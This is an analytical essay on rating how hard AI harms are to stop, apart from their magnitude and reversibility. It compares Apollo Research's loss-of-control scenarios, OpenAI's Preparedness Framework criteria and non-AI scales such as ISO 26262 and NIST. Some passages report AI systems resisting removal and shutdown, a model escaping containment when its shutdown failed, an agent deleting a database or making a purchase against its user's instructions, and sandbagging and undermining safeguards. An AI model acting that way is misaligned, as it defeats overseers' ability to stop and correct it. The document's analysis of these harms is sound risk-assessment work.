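# Rating how hard an AI harm is to stop, alongside how large it is

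## Stopping a harm, undoing it, and how large it is

People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually rate each risk by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. What anyone should do about a harm also depends on other properties, such as how hard it is to stop once it has begun. For example, a chatbot might give bad medical advice to a thousand people over a month, while another program might leak a thousand medical files in one second. The two may do about the same amount of damage, but only the chatbot's owners have a month in which to step in.

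*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the usual practice. It cites ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, under which organisations rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. In late 2025 the researchers asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant for instance more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Two risks, AI systems with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of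 5, though the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. Readers can't tell from either the mean severity or the chance of catastrophe whether the harm would happen all at once or over months.

The experts also rated the risks on the assumption that organisations and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Under that assumption, the number of risks with a chance of catastrophe above 10% fell from 18 to five. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* shows these shifts as lines from each risk's old position to its new one, but it doesn't show whether a risk moved because fewer harms start or because responders stop them sooner. One question from the first Singapore Conference on AI, in 2023, lists severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability as separate matters on which opinions differ.

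An expert who estimates a death toll probably pictures somebody reacting at some point, so an estimate of severity already depends on some assumed response. But the estimate need not include who reacts or when, and two experts who give the same number may have pictured quite different responses.

### Halting, interrupting and repairing

Every harm has a source, the AI system or person whose actions produce it. The source starts a chain of events, called the harm process, that leaves damage behind. This process may continue after someone stops the source. A responder can try to stop the source, interrupt the process or repair the damage.

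Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use these distinctions in a study of how humans might lose control of AI systems. They rate scenarios partly by "persistence", or how hard the harm is to interrupt. This covers the difficulty of both preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and interrupting the process it has already started. It does not cover the difficulty of repairing the damage. They compare the harm to a row of falling dominoes, which a responder may stop partway without standing the fallen ones up again.

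With much everyday software, nobody needs to distinguish stopping a harm from undoing it. Someone who catches a program deleting files can stop the loss by closing it, then restore the files from the bin. Three invented cases show how the two tasks can differ.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant posts a file of psychiatric records to a public web page. A technician notices within a minute and withdraws the assistant's access with one click. Stopping the assistant is easy, but strangers have already downloaded the file, and nobody can undo the disclosure. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast in a test of AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Its example of high reversibility is a soft-deleted file, which the user can restore, and its example of low reversibility is confidential information exposed to the public.

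Now suppose a fraudster sets an agent to send false invoices to small firms from thousands of rented email accounts. Blocking one account achieves little, because the agent moves to the next, and the flood goes on for five weeks. Most of the damage, however, consists of payments. The banks have a record of each one and over the following months they return the money. (Not quite everything comes back: a firm that went bankrupt in the third week for want of cash does not revive with the refund.)

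Finally, an agent that writes a town's public notices publishes a false warning that the tap water is poisoned. Staff shut the agent down after two minutes and delete the notice, but residents have already forwarded it, shops sell out of bottled water and a dialysis clinic cancels its afternoon appointments. The harm keeps growing for a day even though the agent is off. To stop it, the town needs someone residents trust to issue a correction on the channels where the warning spread.

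### The basic terms

Magnitude is how many people a harm affects and how badly, or its cost in money. Writers on AI risk use different terms for this. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for risk assessment, defines "severity" as the magnitude or intensity of negative impacts. In the scoring guide of *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), severity means only intensity, and "magnitude" means how many people the harm could affect. The guide also lists persistence under magnitude, but its scale measures only the number of people affected, from a small number to the majority of society. Scores from different studies may therefore measure different things, even when they share a label.

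Stoppability is how feasible it is to interrupt a harm after it has begun and before it reaches its full extent. A safeguard that works before the harm begins is prevention. Shang and colleagues define oversight as the extent to which someone can review or intercept an action before it takes effect, so oversight is a form of prevention, though it is closely related to stoppability. When they rewrote their scenarios to remove that review, 52.3% of the cases in which an AI model had acted safely became unsafe. The models did not necessarily act less cautiously in all of those cases, since an action that is harmless when a person must confirm it can be harmful when it runs immediately.

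It is easy to confuse how large a harm is with how hard it is to stop, because a harm that lasts longer usually does more damage. Stix and colleagues relied on that link when they used a single dollar estimate to place each of twelve scenarios on both of their scales. The link doesn't hold for harms like the one-second leak, which is large, brief and practically impossible to interrupt.

Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage or make up for it afterwards. Policies sometimes call damage that nobody can put right "irremediable". A bank that returns a stolen payment undoes the loss, while a hospital that compensates a patient for published records only makes up for it.

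Speed is how quickly damage accumulates. The natural measure is damage per hour for a steady harm and doubling time for a harm that spreads by copying. Doubling time is how long it takes the number of copies or victims to double.

Time to stop is the time from the first harmful act to the end of the harm process. It has four parts:

time to stop = detection + decision + execution + run-on

Run-on is harm that continues after someone has halted the source. In the water notice case, suppose the staff took 90 seconds to notice the mistake, 20 to decide and 10 to shut the agent down, and the rumour then continued for 24 hours. A faster off switch would have shortened the harm by at most 10 seconds.

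A harm's speed and its time to stop give a first estimate of how much of it a responder can avert. If a harm would reach a full extent *M* at a steady rate *r*, and takes time *T* to stop, the responder averts a share 1 − *rT*/*M* of it, or none if *T* is longer than *M*/*r*. The chatbot with the bad medical advice reaches its thousand people in 30 days, so owners who need three days to stop it spare 90% of them. The leak is over in one second, so owners who need three days to stop it spare nobody. Few real harms are so steady, and the rate will often drop during run-on, but comparing *T* with *M*/*r* is a useful start.

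A published stopping time may cover only one of the four parts. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that lets the company halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Those 35 seconds cover only execution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says teams should pause an activity if nobody has dismissed a warning as a false alarm within 30 minutes, so the decision can take about fifty times as long as the halt.

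### Who does the stopping

How hard a harm is to stop depends on who is responding. The obstacles that Stix and colleagues found in the scenarios they read were missing technical knowledge, scarce resources and failures of coordination, all of which are facts about the responders. A baker who receives one of the false invoices can decline to pay it but can't stop the flood of them, while the bank that holds the fraudster's account can freeze it in an afternoon if someone tells the bank. A usable rating therefore names a responder and that responder's means, for example "the receiving bank, by freezing the account, within a day of the first complaint".

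The right responder to a harm is often someone other than the victim. Saeri and colleagues break responsibility for a risk into capability (who can address it), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). Their experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. If a victim notices a harm first and a distant company has to stop it, the time the victim takes to reach the company adds to the time to stop.

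Much of what developers have written about severe harms is in their frontier safety policies, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities they track and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models commits its signatories to adopt such a policy, with tiers of risk, the safeguards needed at each tier and a statement of who is responsible for what (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit that code and a Californian law, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

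The European code also ties risk to the probability and severity of harm, following the definition in the EU's AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades AI developers' safety policies, includes a criterion on whether the developer states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. One policy scored 0% on this criterion because it described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probabilities.

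Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing and recovering from a harmful event. The fullest guidance comes from cybersecurity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes responders containing an incident, eradicating it and recovering from it. These steps correspond roughly to interrupting the process, removing the source and repairing the damage. The report also notes that organisations once usually finished response and recovery within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. A rating of how hard a harm is to stop depends mainly on incident response, because the safeguards that a policy triggers before a model's release operate before any harm begins.

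### The rater's questions

Someone who sets out to rate stoppability has five questions to answer. The order matters, since each answer limits what the next can be.

1. What must the responder stop? A rater who writes "the agent" for the false water notice will arrive at two minutes, and one who writes "the rumour" will arrive at a day.

2. Who will stop it, and with what means? The answer should name an organisation or a post, along with the access, authority and skill that the stop requires.

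3. How fast can that responder act, compared with the speed of the harm? The estimate should include detection, decision, execution and run-on, even where some of them are guesses.

4. What does the stop cost? Halting a system also halts its useful work, and a physical system may lack a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without causing harm. NIST's 2012 guidance, which the 2025 edition replaced, had responders weigh such matters before containing an incident. In the summary in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, the criteria include the need to keep services available, the time and resources a measure takes, whether it works fully or only in part, and how long it will hold. Readiness costs something as well: OpenAI puts the computing cost of its monitoring at about 20% of the computing it monitors.

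5. Has anyone tested the stop? A rater who counted on OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September 2026 would have expected a halt soon after the first 18 minutes, but as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported, the alert came within 15 minutes, a person acknowledged it three minutes later, the shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

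## Scales that rate stopping or undoing apart from magnitude

Several published scales rate a property of harm other than its magnitude. Most come from outside AI and grade reversibility, so a rater can learn from them how much repair a harm will require but little about how to end it. Car engineers grade whether a driver can avoid an injury in the seconds after a fault, which is closer to rating how hard a harm is to stop. The closest match within AI is Apollo Research's 2025 taxonomy, which has an axis for how hard a harm is to interrupt.

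### Undoing the damage

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a company judges the severity of its impact on human rights by the impact's "scale, scope and irremediable character". An interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), defines scale as the gravity of the impact and scope as the number of people affected. An impact is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Financial compensation is relevant only to the extent that it can bring about that restoration.

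The UN scale has no levels. An impact can count as severe on any one of the three grounds, though the guide says that impacts of greater scale or scope are often harder to remedy. A company may not put off dealing with a severe impact merely because it is improbable. Whether it may wait depends largely on whether anyone could remedy the damage later.

This scale rates whether a harm can be undone, but Principle 24 also takes time into account. Under it, a company that can't deal with all its impacts at once should start with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make irremediable. In the guide's example, a company has unfairly dismissed a group of workers. If it takes too long to put this right, they will have moved away to find other jobs and will be harder to reinstate. How reversible a harm is can therefore depend on how fast somebody responds, so an early rating may be wrong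 weeks later.

The guide defines an "actual" impact as one that has occurred or is occurring, so it does not separate ongoing harms from those that are over. Its closest concept to stoppability is leverage, a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. Suppose a clothing retailer learns that a supplier has been passing its embroidery to children working at home. The children are equally badly off whether the retailer buys 5% or 90% of the supplier's output, but a retailer that buys 90% can probably end the practice with one letter. Leverage, like stoppability, therefore depends on who is responding. Under the UN principles, leverage affects what a company should do about an impact, but not how severe the impact is rated.

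The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adapted these terms for AI in a method called HUDERIA, which its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted in November 2024. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider scale, scope, reversibility and probability. For the false notice about poisoned tap water, they would ask how badly it would affect residents, how many it might reach, whether the town could put things right and how likely it was. None of the four variables requires assessors to estimate how long the rumour would last or identify who could end it.

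Canada's federal government grades reversibility in levels. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production, and the result determines which requirements apply. As the directive stood in 2024, its four levels ran as follows:

- Level I: little or no impact, with effects that are reversible and brief.
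- Level II: moderate impact, with effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term.
- Level III: high impact, with effects that are difficult to reverse and ongoing.
- Level IV: very high impact, with effects that are irreversible and perpetual.

At levels III and IV, where a department could not easily undo a mistake, the directive relies on prevention and requires a person to make the final decision.

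It would be easy to read these levels as a pure scale of reversibility, and in 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* encouraged that reading by describing the levels as "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". By 2026 the wording in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had become more modest: the levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility, as well as with the system's context and the risk attached to its data. The newer wording fits the mechanism better. A department answers a questionnaire, the answers add up to a percentage, and the percentage falls into the range for one of the levels. Two projects can reach level III by different routes, one because its mistakes would be hard to reverse and the other because it handles sensitive data about people in a precarious position.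 A rater who wants to know about reversibility has to go back to the individual answers. (Departments must publish their final results, so an outsider can at least look.)

Duration in the Canadian sense also doesn't distinguish the time taken to stop a harm from the time taken to undo it. If a system wrongly refuses a family its housing benefit, the family might go without it for two years because nobody could correct the system, or because somebody corrected it in a week but the back payments took the rest of the time. The assessment would give both cases the same duration.

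Cybersecurity had its own scale until last year. NIST's 2012 incident guidance had responders rate an incident's effect on the organisation's services, its effect on information, and its recoverability. Recoverability had four grades. An incident was "regular" if the organisation could predict the recovery time and had the resources it needed, "supplemented" if it could predict the time but needed more resources, "extended" if it couldn't predict the time and needed outside help, and "not recoverable" if recovery was impossible. NIST's example of the last grade was sensitive data that an attacker had taken and posted publicly.

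These grades improve on the UN and Canadian wordings by taking the responder's resources into account. The same infected server might be a regular incident for a bank with its own security team and an extended one for a village school. But the grades still measure how hard an incident is to undo, so the hospital's leak of psychiatric records would get the worst recoverability grade even though it would be easy to stop.

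The 2025 edition drops the four grades. It groups its recommendations under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and leaves organisations to set their own criteria for ranking incidents. Anyone who wants a recoverability scale from NIST has to use the superseded document.

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, sort 66 types of harm into 11 categories and rank the categories from most to least irreversible. Environmental harm comes first, followed by damage to physical infrastructure and then physical or medical harm. Economic harm to companies and financial harm to individuals come last, because compensation, insurance or a new job can often make up for the loss.

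The ranking could serve as a rough default for a rater who knows nothing else about a case, but the categories are too broad for more than that. Physical or medical harm, for example, covers both death and a sprained wrist. Infrastructure probably ranks high partly because damage to it can kill people. Khan and Prithula describe such damage as partly reversible but add that loss of life can make it irreversible. Their table also gives each category a typical duration, but these entries seem to be misaligned with the categories. The note beside economic harm, for instance, concerns mistaken arrest and political exile. A reader who wants the durations would need to match them to the categories by the content of the notes.

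Khan and Prithula's short list of "meta-harms", the features that shape how harms emerge and spread, is more useful for rating stoppability. It includes long delays before a harm appears, feedback loops that reinforce a harm, and opacity. Delays and opacity make a harm take longer to detect, and feedback loops lengthen its run-on. Khan and Prithula do not score any of these features, so the parts of their taxonomy most relevant to stopping a harm have no scale.

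### Avoiding the injury

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates how severe an injury could be separately from people's ability to avoid it. Engineers rate a malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly the malfunction could injure someone. Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in that situation. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid the injury by reacting in time.

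A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a required safety level. The levels run from A, the least strict, to D, and below A the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough. Take a fault that could kill someone (S3) in a situation that makes up more than a tenth of driving time (E4). With severity and exposure fixed at these values, the requirement depends on controllability alone:

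| Controllability | Who could usually avoid the injury | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | practically everyone | ordinary quality management |
| C1 | at least 99% of drivers or others involved | B |
| C2 | at least 90% | C |
| C3 | fewer than 90% | D |

The possible injury is the same in every row, but a manufacturer has to meet much stricter rules for a fault in C3 than for one in C1. At level D, for example, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation, ten times as strict as at level C. A fault that could cause only milder injuries can also require the same level as a potentially fatal one if it is harder to control. With the same exposure, level B applies both to a fault that could cause only light or moderate injuries (S1) but that many drivers couldn't avoid (C3), and to a potentially fatal fault that 99% of drivers could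 avoid.

Controllability measures whether the driver can avoid an injury after a fault has occurred. Whether this counts as stopping the harm depends on when the rater considers the harm to have started. It is a kind of stoppability, on a scale of seconds, if the harm starts with the malfunction, but it is prevention if the harm starts at the collision.

The format is worth borrowing in either case, because it replaces a vague judgement about difficulty with the share of people who would succeed. An engineer can put a few dozen drivers in a simulator, make the steering pull to the left and count how many stay in their lane. A company that runs an AI agent with access to payments could test its on-call staff in a similar way, by triggering a realistic alert at an unannounced hour and counting how many halt the agent before the money leaves. However, a driver is already in the car and usually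 looking at the road, while the people who would have to stop an AI agent may not know for days that anything is wrong. Because the test starts with an alert, its success rate would not account for that delay.

### Persistence in loss-of-control scenarios

Stix and colleagues wanted a usable definition of "loss of control", not a general scale of stoppability. The term had begun to appear in laws and company policies without an agreed meaning. One disagreement they found was over whether the term depends on people's ability to regain control. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, reserves it for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes harms that someone can easily stop. The European code of practice applies it more widely, to the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

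Since the definitions didn't settle the matter, they reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find the scenarios that researchers had in mind. A passage counted as a scenario if it narrated the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could bring the outcome about. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, then narrowed these to the 12 whose outcomes were specific enough for them to estimate a cost in dollars. For half of the 12 they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the other half they made their own rough calculation.

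Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The other eight are two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, and one each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and manipulation of people. The estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

Stix and colleagues placed the scenarios on two axes, severity (their term for magnitude) and persistence. Persistence has two components, how hard it is to prevent further harmful actions (halting the source) and how hard it is to interrupt the process already under way (cutting short the harm that continues after the source is halted).

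Halting the source of a harm and halting the process it started can differ in difficulty. In one of the infrastructure scenarios, called CyberChain Reaction, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Much of the difficulty there is in halting the source. In an engineered pandemic, almost all of it would be in halting the process, because switching off the AI that designed a pathogen does nothing for people who have already caught it. A single persistence score would hide this difference, and a health ministry and a data centre operator would each need to know which problem they faced.

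From the plot Stix and colleagues derived three classes:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. Its upper boundary is a cost of about $1.4 billion. In 2011 a US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the researchers adjusted that figure for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this class.
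- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios are here.

No scenario fell into the Deviation class, and even the least expensive cost more than 20 times the threshold. Stix and colleagues conclude that the term should not cover the everyday failures of present systems. Their two examples of such failures are a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

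They describe deviations as simple to stop at little or no cost, which is doubtful for both examples. It was presumably easy to prevent either system from doing anything further, but the deletion and the purchase were each a single act, complete before anybody could interrupt it. These incidents are minor because they were small, rather than because they were easy to stop.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends different legal obligations, standards and responses for each class of event, so the classification matters. The taxonomy, which the summary calls approximate, is meant to give policymakers a vocabulary. It works well enough for that, since "bounded loss of control" conveys both that an event is very bad and that people can still end it, which "catastrophe" doesn't.

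### One dollar figure for both axes

The trouble lies in how the scenarios got their positions. Stix and colleagues converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100 with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $30 billion gives a score of 71, and the $1.4 billion threshold gives 62. Both axes rest on the same cost estimate, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of the plot. Because the method produces this perfect correlation, the plot is not evidence of whether severity and persistence are related.

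Stix and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the scenarios in the literature rarely go into how hard the harm would be to interrupt, which made persistence too difficult to estimate separately. They accept that the two measures need not be equivalent in every case, but believe they nearly are for these 12. They cite as support studies in which longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises cost more than shorter ones.

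Those studies make it plausible that longer duration raises cost for a given kind of event. A two-day blackout in Lyon will cost more than a one-day blackout there. But different kinds of event can cost the same and take different lengths of time to end, so a rater can't infer persistence from a dollar figure alone. A fraud that drains $10 million an hour and takes 100 hours to stop would cost $1 billion, as would a faulty trading program that loses $1 billion in its single hour of operation. Each would score 61 on both axes, though the fraud took 100 times as long to end.

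The three classes rest on a single number, so in practice they are bands of cost. They leave no proper place for a small harm that nobody can get rid of, or for a very large harm that somebody can end at once. An example of the first is a nuisance program that keeps reinfecting home routers for a decade and takes up a few minutes of each owner's time a month. Deviation covers only events that are both minor and easy to contain, so the program doesn't fit there, and its cost is far too low for it to count as bounded loss of control.

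The choice of scenarios may also have strengthened the link. The last filter tested whether a scenario had enough detail for a cost estimate, but nobody tested for detail about the response. Some of the 28 scenarios that failed might have had useful information about who could step in and when. Stix and colleagues also left out gradual human disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over their roles, because its outcome is so uncertain. It may be one of the harms where the difficulty of stopping is most distinct from the damage done so far.

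An independent measure of persistence would first need a unit that does not come from the damage. The obvious candidate is the time to stop, in hours, for a named responder. The two components should have separate estimates, so that a pandemic can score low for halting the AI and high for halting the spread. The people who make these estimates should not see the cost figures, since anyone who has just read "$500 billion" will be inclined to think of the event as hard to stop. (How closely such raters would agree with one another is a further problem.)

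Each scenario would also need to state who notices the harm, what access they have and what happens when they try to intervene. The set would need some small harms that are hard to stop and some large ones that are easy to stop, chosen in advance, because there is no way to tell whether size and difficulty vary separately if every scenario is a disaster that ran out of control. Extinction needs separate treatment because no responder is left, so time to stop can't be measured and the scenario takes the highest value on both axes by definition. A third of Apollo's scenarios end in extinction, so including them would produce a correlation between size and difficulty whatever the other eight looked like.

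Stix and colleagues mention other possible measures of severity. One would give each affected person a number between 0 and 1 for the damage to their health, and another would use wellbeing. With either one, the plot would show two different numbers, but persistence would still be based on cost.

### A rating exercise without a stopping axis

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues has no axis for stopping. Its severity scale covers ten areas of harm, from physical injury to the loss of democratic norms. Reversibility appears explicitly in only one of them, damage to the environment, where a negligible harm is minor and reversible and a severe one may be irreversible. The scale therefore prompted experts to consider whether harm could be undone when they rated environmental damage, but not when they rated fraud. A direct loss of $50 million counts as "substantial" whether or not the banks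 later recover the money.

The researchers acknowledge this omission, which seems to have been deliberate. They asked what could go wrong and who should take responsibility, but not how tractable each risk is or which measures would work. They point out that a catastrophic risk nobody can effectively mitigate may call for restrictions on deployment, a moratorium or efforts to help society adapt, while a moderate risk that is easy to fix calls for a different response. A government cannot tell from their ranking which of these situations it is in.

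The experts' second set of ratings, for which they assumed pragmatic measures, might indicate how hard each risk is to stop. If a risk's second rating is much lower than its first, perhaps the risk is easier to stop. For example, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell by about ten percentage points to 7%, and the chance from dangerous capabilities fell by a similar amount to 12%.

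Saeri and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences. A large fall may mean that the experts consider a risk tractable, that measures are already under way, or that the risk started high and had further to fall, and the study's design can't separate these explanations. They also deliberately kept the description of the pragmatic measures short, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The falls in mean severity also differ little between risks, ranging from 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale.

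In their written comments, the experts considered how hard risks are to stop. One called the centralisation of power perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which produces dynamics that are "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone". Another expected cyberattacks to continue indefinitely. The experts had no scale on which to record these judgements about persistence, so a reader who sees only the severity scores will miss them.

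Saeri and colleagues propose a further Delphi study on how effective and tractable different measures are. Such a study could also have experts rate directly how hard each risk is to stop, but it would need narrower items than these 24 risks. The category of weapons and cyberattacks, for instance, covers both a state's programme of autonomous weapons and one person misusing an off-the-shelf tool. A police force might stop that person in an afternoon but cannot stop the state's programme, so an expert who had to give a single stopping time for both could only guess at an average.

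## How frontier safety policies and AI laws treat irreversible harm

Few AI developers grade how hard a harm is to stop or undo. Several instead set conditions that a risk must meet before they track it. They build tests and safeguards for risks that meet every condition and leave the rest to other teams and rules. OpenAI adopted five such conditions in April 2025, one of which covers both speed and irreversibility.

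### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the company's frontier safety policy. It deals only with "severe harm", by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety measures for lesser harms. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which the company measures at each major deployment, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

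1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model in this area would produce severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with so little skill, using the tools that existed before frontier AI (OpenAI suggests 2021 as the cut-off).
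5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, the severe harms are either "immediately felt" or "inevitable", because no feasible measure would remedy them.

In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta with part of this list. About ten weeks earlier, Meta (2025) had published a policy with four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's wording of the last criterion is almost identical. Its main addition was measurability, although Meta's first criterion already called for threat scenarios that testers could simulate. Meta's definition of catastrophic also mentions "potentially irreversible" effects, but this phrase probably excludes very little, since almost any catastrophe is potentially irreversible.

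### Two properties joined by "or"

The fifth criterion covers two different properties, speed and lack of remedy. Either one is enough, and neither is the same as being hard to interrupt. Here are three invented harms, each large enough to count as severe:

| Harm | Do people feel it at once? | Can anyone put it right? | Is it hard to interrupt? | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
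| A faulty trading program causes $300 billion of losses in four minutes, and exchanges later cancel the trades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital software sets the dose of a common drug slightly too high for two years, and thousands of patients suffer permanent nerve damage | No | No | No, once someone notices | Yes |
| Fraudulent agents take $200 billion over three years, opening new accounts whenever a bank closes the old ones, and the banks eventually refund the victims | No | Yes | Yes | No |

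The fraud would take a response team the longest to deal with, but it is the only one of the three that fails. The dosing error passes, though a pharmacist could end it in an afternoon by correcting one number. The phrase "immediately felt" also refers only to when people start to suffer. People suffer within minutes of a blackout in a heatwave, whether the grid operator needs an hour or a month to end it.

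The other half of the criterion can be read in two ways, the first of which is closer to stoppability. Strictly, OpenAI describes an outcome, such as the release of a pathogen, and the harms that follow from it, such as deaths. If "inevitable" means that no measure could prevent those deaths, the criterion tests whether anyone could interrupt the harm process after the release. If it means only that deaths can't be reversed, every harm that kills thousands of people meets the criterion, and only financial losses and curable injuries could fail it.

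OpenAI doesn't choose between these readings. Its description of the worst biological risk, millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards", fits the first, because safeguards such as vaccines work by cutting an epidemic short. Even under that reading, a harm either meets the criterion or doesn't. OpenAI doesn't specify who must respond or how quickly, and it alone decides when a measure is too slow or too costly to count as feasible.

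The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives clearer reasoning for a condition like this. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It lists "velocity and irreversibility" among four features of the risks for which frontier safety policies are most useful, because such risks usually come without adequate warning and developers may have no time to react. This is an argument about time to stop, since a developer has to prevent a harm that nobody will be able to interrupt. Speed and irreversibility are only proxies for whether a harm can be interrupted, and they work well for a leak that lasts a second but poorly for a fraud that lasts three years.

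### What passed the gate

OpenAI has three Tracked Categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is an AI system's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold would create a kind of threat with no precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

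Biological and chemical weapons easily meet the fifth criterion. A nerve agent harms people at once, and a contagious pathogen keeps killing after its release. Cyberattacks meet it less clearly. An attack that shuts down a hospital network has immediate effects, but engineers can often restore the machines from backups. When somebody copies a company's designs, the company may not notice for a year. OpenAI also worries about a less direct risk from cyber capability. A model that could act on its own for long periods and evade monitoring might compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk.

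Self-improvement fits OpenAI's criterion of irremediable harm least well, because faster research doesn't itself hurt anyone. OpenAI calls the risk "potentially irremediable" because a rapid acceleration in capabilities would be hard to track and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. A model would show one sign of reaching the Critical threshold if it brought about a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and kept this up for several months. It is reasonable to fear that human oversight would fall behind and not catch up, but the criterion is about the harms that follow a given outcome, and OpenAI can't yet describe those harms.

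Five other capabilities became Research Categories, for which OpenAI develops threat models and tests but does not apply the full tracking process. One is nuclear and radiological capability, even though a nuclear explosion is about as instantaneous and irremediable as a harm can be. OpenAI left this capability out of full tracking because nobody can study nuclear weapons development properly outside a classified setting, and because building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialised equipment.

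Another Research Category is autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. It could well produce the harms that are hardest to stop. OpenAI put it on the research list, along with the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction, because the threat models were not mature enough. The remaining two categories are sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and undermining safeguards, which matter mainly because they would weaken protection against other risks. OpenAI gave neither speed nor lack of remedy as a reason for putting any of the five on the list. It seems to have decided more cases on measurability and the maturity of the threat models than on the fifth criterion.

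OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of the policy but left it off even the research list in the update. It wrote that the policy covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not name a criterion or say that it excluded persuasion because propaganda usually works gradually. It added that many of these problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists the measures that apply instead: the company's published rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

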